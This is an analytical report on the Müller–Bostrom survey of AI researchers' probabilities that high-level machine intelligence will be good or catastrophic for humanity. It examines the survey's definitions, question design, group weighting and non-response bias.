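# The Müller–Bostrom survey question on whether high-level machine intelligence will be good or catastrophic for humanity

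## The survey and the four groups it asked

Between autumn 2012 and spring 2013, the philosophers Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short online questionnaire to four groups of people who worked on artificial intelligence or its theory. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs, how soon far more capable machines would follow, and whether the result would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave bad outcomes a 31% probability, including 18% for "existential catastrophe".

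At the time, some people expected very capable machines within a few decades and thought them dangerous, while others ignored the matter or took it for science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how these views were distributed. They wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" rather than to get well-founded predictions, and they advised readers to take the results with some grains of salt. They still argued that if experts thought superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human kind) likely within decades and quite possibly bad, that was reason enough to study its effects beforehand. Neither man was disinterested. Bostrom was writing a book about this danger, and the invitation letter told recipients that the book would use their answers.

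### Earlier polls

Researchers had been asked about the danger of machine intelligence four decades earlier. In February 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in *Nature* on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Almost all of those polled thought human-level machines were at least twenty years away. *Michie Survey*, an entry by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, dates the poll to 1972 and adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. His article gives few details of the method, and the answers were in words, so they cannot be compared with an average of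 18%.

The survey's direct forerunner was an informal poll of attendees at a conference on machine intelligence that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. In that poll, HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence".

### Two definitions

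For the larger survey, Müller and Bostrom kept the initials HLMI but changed their meaning to "high-level machine intelligence", which the questionnaire defined as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were each associated with a particular camp, and respondents might react to the camp instead of the question. They also wanted to avoid the idea of a single "human level" and to define the machine by what it can do, so that respondents would not first have to decide whether a machine can think or be conscious.

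*Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the PT-AI page where Müller and Bostrom published respondents' remarks, includes several complaints about the definition's phrase "most human professions". One anonymous respondent pointed out that the answer depends on how finely professions are divided. The target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if "nuclear fission researcher" and hundreds of similar specialties are counted separately. The same respondent was unsure whether machines had already met the definition, if a system built for a single profession counts. The privacy campaigner Caspar Bowden wondered whether the definition required robots with bodies, since software might do the work of an accountant or a lawyer but hardly that of a tennis player. Another respondent thought that a bundle of narrow programs might meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

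These are fair objections, and they matter for the question about good and bad outcomes, because a person who pictures a bundle of office software and a person who pictures an artificial mind are judging the effects of different things. When Bostrom (2014) presented the results in *Superintelligence*, he went back to spelling out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", but quoted the questionnaire's definition unchanged. Later surveyors kept the initials but made the definition stricter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey report by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, defines HLMI as achieved only when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

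The second term, existential catastrophe, is Bostrom's own, and the questionnaire used it to describe the worst of the five outcomes without explaining it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) had defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but would fall outside this definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

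Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which appeared while the survey was under way, sorted existential risks into four classes, and in three of them some people survive, at least for a time. The paper defines the classes in terms of technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

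- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilization collapses for good.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them permanently.

"Humanity" also has a special sense here. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) explained that the replacement of human beings by intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives. One respondent, David Davenport, expressed a similar view in a comment on the survey. He thought superior machines would likely replace humanity, if humanity did not wipe itself out first, and called this "probably a good thing", an evolutionary step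 like the one from Neanderthals to modern humans. Under Bostrom's definition, he could consistently expect the end of *Homo sapiens* and assign no probability to existential catastrophe, whereas a respondent with the same expectation who took the term to mean human extinction would have had to assign it a substantial probability.

We don't know how many respondents knew the technical meaning. People who had just attended a conference on the risks of general AI probably did, but a much-cited specialist in machine vision may well have read the phrase as "everyone dies". The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) itself called "existential risk" jargon in a technical report on how to define the term, and thought "extinction risk" would be clear to everyone.

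### The questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom kept the form short to get as many answers as possible. It had four questions on the future of AI, three on the respondent and a box for comments. Only people they invited could take part, and they promised anonymity in the invitation letter.

In the first question, respondents selected the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. The list included artificial neural networks, faster hardware, whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) and the option that no method ever would. In the second, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined median for 50% was 2040. In the third, they estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The combined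 answers were 10% and 75%. The fourth question was about HLMI's impact on humanity.

### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom approached four existing groups, one after another, over about half a year, rather than drawing a random sample of AI researchers.

| Group | Asked in | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
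| AGI | December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100 | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% |

PT-AI stands for "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence", a conference that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Its participants leaned towards theory, mostly did no technical work, and often distrusted large claims about easy progress. One of the keynote speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had spent forty years arguing that AI research rested on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the list of speakers was a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others such as cognitive scientists. (That summary gives the group's response rate as 43%. In fact 43 is the number of people who answered.)

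The AGI (artificial general intelligence) group came from two conferences held in Oxford in December 2012, AGI-12 and AGI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. People in the AGI community think the field should return to its original goal of building machines with general intelligence, after decades of work on narrow tasks. Most of them do technical work. They had chosen to travel to a meeting about general AI, and many had just heard talks on its dangers, so it is unsurprising that nearly two thirds of them replied.

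EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers in the field. About one in ten members answered the survey, but Müller and Bostrom could not tell which ones because they had written to the association's mailing list.

For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most cited AI authors of all years from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly papers, and replaced those who had died with the next living authors on the list. This group also does mostly technical work. Its members tend to be older than the average academic, and many are based in the United States. Müller and Bostrom's letter to them mentioned their "prominence in the field" and included a request to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", and 29 of them replied.

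People in the first two groups knew who was asking, since they had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted. Most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of either man. Response rates were higher in the first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 answers, just over two thirds. The Greek researchers and the hundred most cited authors, who best fit the ordinary idea of an AI expert, supplied 55 answers together, fewer than the AGI group alone.

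The 170 responses came from somewhat fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them a single invitation and counted the reply in every group to which the person belonged. Computer science was the home discipline in 107 of the 170 responses, philosophy in 20, and psychology or cognitive science in 14. Respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

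Some well-known researchers took part and signed their comments, including Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton, Tom Dietterich and Bart Selman. J. Mark Bishop used his signed comment to express reservations about the sample. He suspected "an over-optimistic bias", meaning too much confidence that HLMI will arrive, unless the survey drew on a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI.

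### Those who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who think HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, might not reply. The results would then suffer from non-response bias, because those who stayed silent would hold different views from those who answered. Dreyfus was one example, and he allowed them to quote him: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that even drawing up such a questionnaire was a waste of time.

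To check whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to fill in the form. They left out EETN, where they could not identify the non-respondents, and the AGI group, which appeared to them "already biased in the opposite direction". Three people responded. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median. The one from PT-AI expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

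Three replies out of 28 are very weak evidence about the other 25, who had now refused twice and presumably included the firmest sceptics. The comparison also covered only the dates. Müller and Bostrom reported no check on non-respondents for the impact question, and it is hard to guess which way their absence skewed the result. Some researchers may have stayed away because they found the whole subject silly, and others because they found it too speculative to put a number on.

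### Publication

The results came out in stages, so people cite the survey under several dates. The first chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) charts the answers to the impact question for TOP100 and for the combined sample. The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the book held that September, describe the values in the chart as "renormalized median" answers. These are medians rescaled to add up to 100%, so they need not match the means in the paper. Bostrom warned that the survey allowed no strong conclusion because of small samples, selection biases and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions. He added that he gave more weight than the respondents did to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

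In 2014 Müller and Bostrom published a three-page version, *Future progress in artificial intelligence: A poll among experts*, in the first issue of *AI Matters*. They also put the raw data and the comments online and, in July 2014, opened a version of the questionnaire to the general public. The full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2016 as a chapter of *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, which Müller edited for Springer. In August 2025 the chapter went up on the preprint server arXiv, where readers can easily mistake it for new work, although the survey answers date from 2012 and 2013.

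## What the impact question asked

In the fourth question, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and judge how positive or negative its "overall impact on humanity, in the long run" would be. They gave a probability for each of five options: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad", and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

On the online form, which Müller and Bostrom reprinted in an appendix, respondents gave each option a whole-number percentage. A running total was green at exactly 100% and red at any other value. Respondents could qualify their answers only in the general comment box at the end, in fewer than 250 words. Several used it to complain about the question.

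### A probability that takes HLMI for granted

A respondent who enters 20, 30, 20, 15 and 15 thinks that if HLMI ever exists, there is a 50% chance that it will be good for humanity and a 30% chance that it will be bad, including a 15% chance of existential catastrophe. These probabilities are degrees of belief, not based on a record of past cases. They also have no date attached, so the catastrophe might come in the year HLMI arrives or centuries later. Someone who expects fifty years of mass unemployment followed by lasting plenty could honestly assign 100% to "extremely good".

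The 15% is a conditional probability. It leaves out the chance that nobody ever builds HLMI, so it is higher than the risk this person thinks humanity actually faces, unless they are certain that HLMI will come. The unconditional risk is a product:

P(catastrophe from HLMI) = P(HLMI ever exists) × P(catastrophe, given that HLMI exists)

If the respondent thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, the result is 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. If the respondent puts that chance at 40%, the result is 6%.

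The survey's averages don't give the overall chance of a good or catastrophic outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Müller and Bostrom never asked how likely HLMI is to exist at all. The closest evidence comes from the second question, which asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could click "never" instead of giving a year, and 28 did so for 90%, seven for 50% and two for 10%. Someone who gives a year for 50% but clicks "never" for 90% must put the chance that HLMI will ever exist between 50% and 90%. If everyone else entered a year, and those who clicked "never" for a lower probability also clicked it for the higher ones, the average chance that HLMI will ever exist is between about 82% and 96%. This range also depends on the second question's assumption that science continues without major disruption.

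Multiplying that range by the average answer to the impact question would still be wrong, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the individual products. For example, one respondent might be certain that HLMI will come and give a 30% chance that it will be catastrophic. Another might give HLMI a 20% chance of coming and a 0% chance of being catastrophic if it does. Their unconditional risks are 30% and 0%, which average 15%. Multiplying their average chance of HLMI (60%) by their average conditional risk (15%) gives only 9%. A correct calculation would have to use the raw data to work out each person's risk before averaging.

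The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke objected to the assumption in a comment on the PT-AI page. He wrote that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believe HLMI is possible, and that forcing "non-believers" to assume it would make their answers hard to interpret. This objection is weak for people who merely think HLMI is unlikely, since people can judge how bad a nuclear war would be without expecting one. It is stronger for people who think the idea of HLMI is confused, because they have no clear situation to judge.

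Some sceptics seem not to have set aside their disbelief when asked to assume that HLMI exists. J. Mark Bishop wrote that his doubts forced him to answer "never" to the second question and "zero" to the third, although respondents were also told to assume HLMI in the third. On the impact question, respondents could not give zero for every outcome, because the five numbers had to add up to 100%, so a sceptic might well have put most of the weight on "more or less neutral". In the 2011 poll, Sandberg and Bostrom found a correlation of 0.8 between a late date for a 10% chance of HLMI and the weight on neutral consequences. Sceptics choosing "neutral" by default could explain this, but the poll had only 35 responses, and some respondents may sincerely have expected a late arrival to change little.

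The sceptics are also hard to identify. Ziemke wanted the first question to include an option for people who doubt that HLMI will ever be achieved. The question did include "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which about 30 people (17.8% of respondents) ticked. Yet only two people clicked "never" when asked by what year there would be a 10% chance of HLMI. Most of the 30 must have given no dates, contradicted themselves or read the option as a milder claim.

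### What belongs in the worst box

The form did not define "existential catastrophe", so the last option, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", mixes answers about extinction with answers about any permanent loss of humanity's potential. It is also the only option with an explanation, and the words in brackets can be read as a definition or as an example. A war that killed half of humanity, after which the survivors recovered, would be only "on balance bad" under the first reading but could be "extremely bad" under the second. Because "extremely good" has no explanation, one respondent may picture a cure for cancer and another a thriving civilization across the galaxy. In the later version, recorded in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, both ends of the scale have an example.

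The problem remains even when a survey gives examples. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on those later surveys, Katja Grace says one of their main limitations is that nobody quite knows which "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagine. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written answers.

The paper adds a further ambiguity by reporting the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although the question was about HLMI, which need only match a typical human in most professions. The 2011 form had covered "human-level (and beyond human-level)" machines. Over the long run, the distinction matters less if superintelligence is likely to follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that far more capable machines would follow within thirty years, but the median was 90% in the AGI group and only 50% in TOP100. Suppose the respondent who put 15% in the last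 box thinks that superintelligence has a 50% chance of ever following HLMI, and that only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. Their estimate of the risk given superintelligence is then 30%, twice the number on the form.

The question also doesn't specify what would cause the outcome. A machine that escapes human control, a war fought with machines and a dictator who uses them to stay in power all count equally. This mattered most to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who predicted in his comment that AI would by default serve military and economic competition, and so would be bad for some people. He thought the main problem was that it would "enable a small group of humans to dominate the rest", not that it would cause extinction. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard expects researchers to solve the technical problems of ethical AI and regards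 the political risks as greater. He thinks the most likely future is one in which the wealthy buy themselves superior minds and people of average intelligence can no longer compete, but the most intelligent provide for those people's physical needs out of compassion.

That future is hard to classify using the survey's options. A respondent who looks at material comfort might call it "on balance good". One who cares about self-government might call it "on balance bad", and if the arrangement were permanent and closed off most of what humanity could become, it would meet Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Respondents could therefore account for Hibbard's fear in their answers, but nobody can identify it in the results. Tijn van der Zant, a roboticist, thought that HLMI from military applications would be much less likely to benefit humanity than HLMI from household robots, but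 he had to combine the two cases into one set of numbers. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the survey, because controlling machines requires different work from controlling their owners.

### Good for whom, and compared with what

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines through reward), made the broadest complaint, writing that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". Among his reasons were that the impact question assumes a single impact on humanity, when people have countless different ideas of good and bad, and that it doesn't specify what the world with HLMI should be compared with.

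On the first point he is right that the form hides disagreement about values. Two people who expect the same future can fill in the boxes differently. The form also requires each of them to reduce mixed effects to one verdict, because the options exclude each other. A participant in the 2011 poll had already remarked that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist. Still, any short question about overall impact requires such a weighing, and people do this when they call the Industrial Revolution good on balance. The objection probably matters least for the worst option, since almost everybody would count the end of humanity as bad.

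Unlike almost everybody else, David Davenport welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity. Sutton, who holds a related view, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He said it could turn out well or badly, but encouraged people to think positively about it. He thought people could choose whether to regard such machines as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Patel accepted that succession was coming but wanted to steer it, as parents try to give their children good values. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everybody can agree on.

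This greatly affects how to read the last box. Two respondents might both be 60% sure that machines will replace human beings. One regards that as the end of everything valuable and puts 60% on "extremely bad", while the other thinks like Davenport and puts 60% on "extremely good". Their average for "extremely bad" is 30%, although neither thinks that human extinction has a 30% chance. The average therefore measures how much probability people give to futures they consider catastrophic, which could be higher or lower than the probability they give to extinction.

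Sutton's other point, about the missing comparison, is harder to answer. The word "impact" suggests a comparison with a future without HLMI, but a respondent could just as well compare the future with the present. Stephen Muggleton, another computer scientist, seems to have had the first comparison in mind when he commented that the many long-term threats to humanity's existence "require all the intelligence we can engineer". A respondent who gives catastrophe a high probability may still want HLMI built. For example, someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself without HLMI and a 15% chance of being destroyed with it could enter 15% in the worst box and still want HLMI as soon as possible, because it lowers the total risk.

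### Numbers for something nobody knows

Claudius Gros, a theoretical physicist in Frankfurt, doubted that anyone could judge the impact. He commented that the questionnaire covered how well machines process information but not what they would want, and that no one can say what robots will do to us without knowing what they will do with their time. In an earlier paper, *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) argued that any advanced intelligence must choose among countless possible goals with limited time, information and computing power, and that humans do this through emotions, which AI research tends to treat as an optional extra.

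The same paper also contains a partial reply. Gros described a second kind of system, a large bank of specialised programs with a layer on top that picks the right one for each task. It would set no goals of its own, which he did not consider a drawback for most practical uses. Such a system might well meet the survey's definition of HLMI, and its effects would then depend on its users' goals. For machines that choose their own goals, ignorance of their motives is a reason to spread the probability widely across possible outcomes. Probabilities are still meaningful in that case, since people use them when they do not know what will happen.

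But if the answers largely express ignorance, the layout of the form may have shaped them. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports, from five studies, that people who divide probability among listed options tend to start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a later replication of related experiments, with 603 American participants, which mostly confirmed the effect but found it weaker.

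An undecided respondent who divides the probability equally among the five options would start with 20% for existential catastrophe and 40% for all bad outcomes. The combined averages of 18% and 31% are uncomfortably close to those figures. If Müller and Bostrom had merged the two bad options into one, the same respondent would have started with 25% for all bad outcomes. They did not try other sets of options, so it is unknown how much the choice of options affected the answers, and people who thought hard could also have given similar numbers.

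The 1% steps are a smaller problem. One anonymous respondent found it very hard to choose between values like 90% and 97%, and would have preferred words such as "high" and "very high". Someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand has to enter 0% or 1%. Grace suspects that many such entries in the later surveys represent tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this hardly affects the mean.

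### The case for a short, open question

Müller and Bostrom wanted a high response rate, and they also tried to keep their questions close to those of earlier polls so that readers could compare the answers. They did not test whether a longer form would have reduced the number of replies, but that is a reasonable guess, given how few of the most cited authors answered even the short one.

The options also had the advantage of leaving open how a good or bad outcome would come about. The "takeover" question in Donald Michie's poll had presupposed a scenario in which machines act against people. Hibbard, who feared other people more than machines, could hardly have expressed his view in answering it. In the later survey he could, as could someone who feared accidents or expected only benefits. Because the five numbers had to add up to 100%, anyone who thought both great benefit and great harm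 very likely had to decide how to divide the probability between them.

One anonymous respondent suggested making the question "less subjective" by listing the events that might disrupt or drive the outcome, asking for a probability for each, and calculating the overall figure from the replies. That would have separated war from loss of control and shown where respondents disagreed. But the form would have been much longer, and any list Müller and Bostrom drew up would have reflected their own ideas of what could go wrong.

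## The answers by group and how the 18% average arises

The 18% figure for existential catastrophe is an average across groups whose own figures range from 6% to 24%. Müller and Bostrom published the group averages in a table. All figures are percentages, and the two columns that add up the good and the bad options are not in their table.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Both good options | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Both bad options |
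|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 41 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 53 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 61 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 52 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

All four groups gave the good outcomes more probability than the bad ones, though in PT-AI the margin was only six points. The groups disagreed most about catastrophe. The AGI group's average probability for it was three times that of TOP100 and four times that of EETN.

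The AGI group put high probabilities on both the best and worst options, 52% in total, while TOP100 put 28% on those two and 72% on the three in between. This fits the AGI group's view that superintelligence was much more likely to follow soon after HLMI than TOP100 thought. Someone who expects machines to far surpass human abilities has little reason to expect a middling outcome.

The averages do not show whether individual members of the AGI group were unsure or whether the group was split between optimists and pessimists. If half of a group is certain of a good outcome and the other half is certain of catastrophe, the averages are the same as if every member had given each outcome a 50% chance. Some respondents took sides in comments that PT-AI published without identifying the writers' groups. Leon Kester thought that unscientific thinking about ethics was "substantially increasing the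 probability of existential catastrophe". Eray Özkural expected people to forget "the imaginary threats posed by evil military robots" once they saw what AI was good for.

### Who supplies the 18%

The recalculated averages below are this report's, not Müller and Bostrom's. They are based on the rounded figures in the table, so they can be off by up to half a percentage point for one option and one percentage point for two options combined.

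If every answer counts equally, the average for existential catastrophe is each group's figure multiplied by its number of respondents, added up and divided by 170:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 2,890 ÷ 170 = 17.0%

That is a point below the published 18%, and rounding does not fully explain the difference. Even if every group's exact average were almost half a point higher than the printed one, the result would still be below 17.5% and round to 17%. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the two good options and the neutral one. It also gives 30.6% for the two bad options combined, which matches the published 31%, so the discrepancy affects only the split between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

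Müller and Bostrom do not explain the one-point discrepancy. Perhaps some people skipped the question. One anonymous respondent commented that they had "no interest or opinion" about the questions. If nine people in EETN and TOP100 had left this one blank, the remaining answers would average about 17.6%. Or the combined averages may count each person once, while the total of 170 counts people in several groups once per group. The discrepancy hardly matters to arguments about AI, but it makes the last digit of the 18% figure uncertain.

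The weights matter far more. The AGI group gave 42% of the answers and accounts for 60% of the 2,890 points in the sum above. Together, AGI and PT-AI gave 68% of the answers and account for 87% of the points. These two groups average about 22% for catastrophe, against about 7% for EETN and TOP100. The combined figure is a weighted average of these two numbers, and the weights depended on which groups Müller and Bostrom approached and how many people in each replied.

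Other proportions give other results:

| Weighting | Existential catastrophe | Both bad options | Both good options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer counts equally | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| Every group counts equally | 14% | 28% | 54% |
| Groups count by people invited | 12% | 25% | 56% |
| PT-AI and AGI only | 22% | 36% | 49% |
| EETN and TOP100 only | 7% | 20% | 60% |

Changing the mix of groups can triple the probability of catastrophe, but the probability of a good outcome stays within about ten percentage points of 50%.

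An average that counts every answer equally describes the people who replied, more than two in five of whom had attended the same pair of conferences in Oxford. Counting every group equally stops groups with more replies from counting for more, but it describes an imaginary field made up of four equal parts. Weighting each group by the number of people invited describes all 549 invitees, provided that those who didn't reply think like the members of their group who did. That is a lot to assume for EETN, which would get 46% of the weight from only 26 replies. Each of those replies would represent nearly ten people, while each reply from the AGI group would represent about one and a half.

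None of these figures represents the view of "AI experts" in general, because Müller and Bostrom didn't define an expert and sample from everyone who met the definition. They surveyed four groups they could reach, and a different choice of groups would have changed the 18% average for catastrophe. Leaving out the AGI group lowers it to about 12%, based on the remaining 98 answers, and leaving out the Greek researchers raises it to about 19%. Müller and Bostrom write that only "a small minority" of the field wanted to pursue general AI directly, yet people from that minority's conferences gave more answers than any other group.

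One could defend the extra weight by arguing that these people had thought hardest about the machines in question. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) makes a similar argument about forecasts of when such machines will arrive, saying that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise because they work on the most closely related projects. But it also warns that people choose such projects because they already believe in them, and that a conference on the impacts of human-level AI probably attracts people who find those impacts worth worrying about. For the impact question, this selection bias seems to matter more than the expertise. Knowing how to design a general learning system does not obviously help anyone judge what societies will do with it, and people who think the matter unimportant are unlikely to attend a conference in Oxford about it.

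### The "theoretical" and the "technical" groups

Beneath the table, Müller and Bostrom remark on a notable difference between the "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, and the "technical" groups, EETN and TOP100. A reader could easily conclude that philosophers, but not the people who build the systems, worry about catastrophe.

The labels don't fit, because the AGI group gave 72 of the 115 answers on the "theoretical" side, and Müller and Bostrom write earlier in the same paper that the "vast majority" of AGI participants do technical work. Of the 111 people invited in this group, seven had come for the AGI Impacts conference alone. The other 104 had attended AGI-12, whose participants AI Impacts also lists as doing technical work.

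Philosophers gave at most 17% of the answers in the two "theoretical" groups, since they gave only 20 answers in the whole survey. Computer scientists gave 107, and at least 52 of those must have come from the "theoretical" groups, because the other two groups, EETN and TOP100, gave only 55 answers in total.

PT-AI does fit the label, but its members, many of them wary of claims about easy progress, had little in common with the AGI group. The two groups gave bad outcomes almost the same total probability, 35% and 36%, but PT-AI put nearly twice as much on "more or less neutral" as the AGI group did and much less on "extremely good".

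Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the AGI group and TOP100, though Müller and Bostrom left out the figures needed to check this. They give standard deviations, which measure how widely answers scatter, for the questions about dates and superintelligence but not for the impact question. If the answers on catastrophe scattered as widely as those on superintelligence within two years of HLMI, which had a standard deviation of 24 points, chance would typically move the AGI average by about 3 points and the TOP100 average by about 4.5. The 16-point gap between them would then be about three times what chance typically produces, while the difference between 6% in EETN and 8% in TOP100 could easily be due to chance.

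There was probably a real difference between people who had come to conferences on the nature and future of AI and people who appeared on a membership list or a citation ranking. Their views on method differed too. In the AGI group, 46% picked whole brain emulation as one of the most promising routes to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. The blogger Scott Alexander divided the groups better in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, contrasting people in the philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields", at around 20%, with people in "normal technical AI research", at around 7%. However, "speculative" is still a loaded word for the work of professional software engineers.

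To test directly whether technical people worry less, Müller and Bostrom could have compared the impact answers of respondents who rated their own technical expertise high with those of respondents who rated it low, regardless of group. They published only the average expertise rating.

### Means and medians

Müller and Bostrom printed both means and medians for the questions on dates and on superintelligence, but only means for the impact question, as a note under the table warns. A few high answers can pull a mean up to a figure that hardly anyone gave. If eight out of ten people put catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 70%, the mean is 18% and the median is 5%. If all ten say 18%, the mean and median are both 18%. Readers therefore can't tell from the published average whether a few respondents were very worried or most were moderately worried.

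The same respondents' answers on superintelligence suggest that this may well have happened. Their median probability for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%, and their mean was 19%. When most people give a low probability, the remaining answers can be much further above it than below it, which raises the mean above the median. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* shows the same effect on a nearly identical impact question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad".

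Means were still a reasonable choice here. Each respondent's five numbers add up to 100%, so the five means do too, apart from rounding, but the medians may not. In the 2023 survey, the medians for the five options add up to only 75%. Bostrom's chart in *Superintelligence* apparently rescales the medians to add up to 100%, but then the bars no longer show the answer of any middle respondent. The mean is also the probability someone should adopt if they have no idea which respondent to trust and give each the same credence. The median would not reflect that some respondents were very worried.

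The mean limits how many people can have been very worried, though it cannot describe the typical expert. An average of 8% among 29 people means that at most four thought catastrophe at least as likely as not. In EETN the limit is three out of 26. In the AGI group it is 35 out of 72, so anywhere from almost none to nearly half of them could have been that pessimistic.

In a small group, one answer can shift the average considerably. One Greek researcher who entered 100% for catastrophe would have accounted for nearly four of the six percentage points in that group's average. Some evidence suggests that concern in the TOP100 group was not confined to a handful of people. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that more than half of its respondents gave the two bad options a combined probability of at least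 15%, so the median was at least 15%, compared with a mean of 21%. It is not known how much of this the typical respondent assigned to catastrophe.

### The answers nobody gave

All these figures cover only people who replied. Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and refused to fill it in because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided" and ignored "the failure of all work in AI".

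Others may have stayed silent because they felt the questions were outside their field. About 15 of the 88 people in PT-AI had come to Thessaloniki for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and several of them did not respond.

Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 non-respondents and got three replies, but this check covered only the dates for HLMI. When a person expects HLMI doesn't determine whether they think it will be harmful, so even a good check on dates would have left the 18% untested. Late respondents often resemble non-respondents more closely than early ones do, so Müller and Bostrom could also have compared the people who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder. They sent reminders after ten and twenty days, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

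The missing answers could change the figures a great deal. In TOP100, 71 people did not reply. If they had given catastrophe 2% on average, the figure for all 100 would be under 4% instead of 8%. If they had given it 20%, the figure would be over 16%. The paper gives no reason to reject either assumption. The average for the whole EETN group is even less certain, because only 26 people replied and about 224 did not.

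The invitation may have made the sample less representative, because the letter to TOP100 gave the full title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and recipients could guess his view before they opened the form. In the later surveys, AI Impacts hid the topic in the invitation and paid people to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that most groups of researchers they compared had responded at similar rates.

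Even that did not satisfy Tom Dietterich, who had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey but had an objection like Dreyfus's to the 2023 one. He declined to take it after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some, like Müller and Bostrom's impact question, required respondents to assume HLMI would be built.

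### The raw data

With the individual answers, anyone could calculate each group's medians, find the source of the one-point gap between 17% and 18%, and check whether people with more technical expertise worried less. The answers would also show whether members of the AGI group disagreed with one another or were each unsure.

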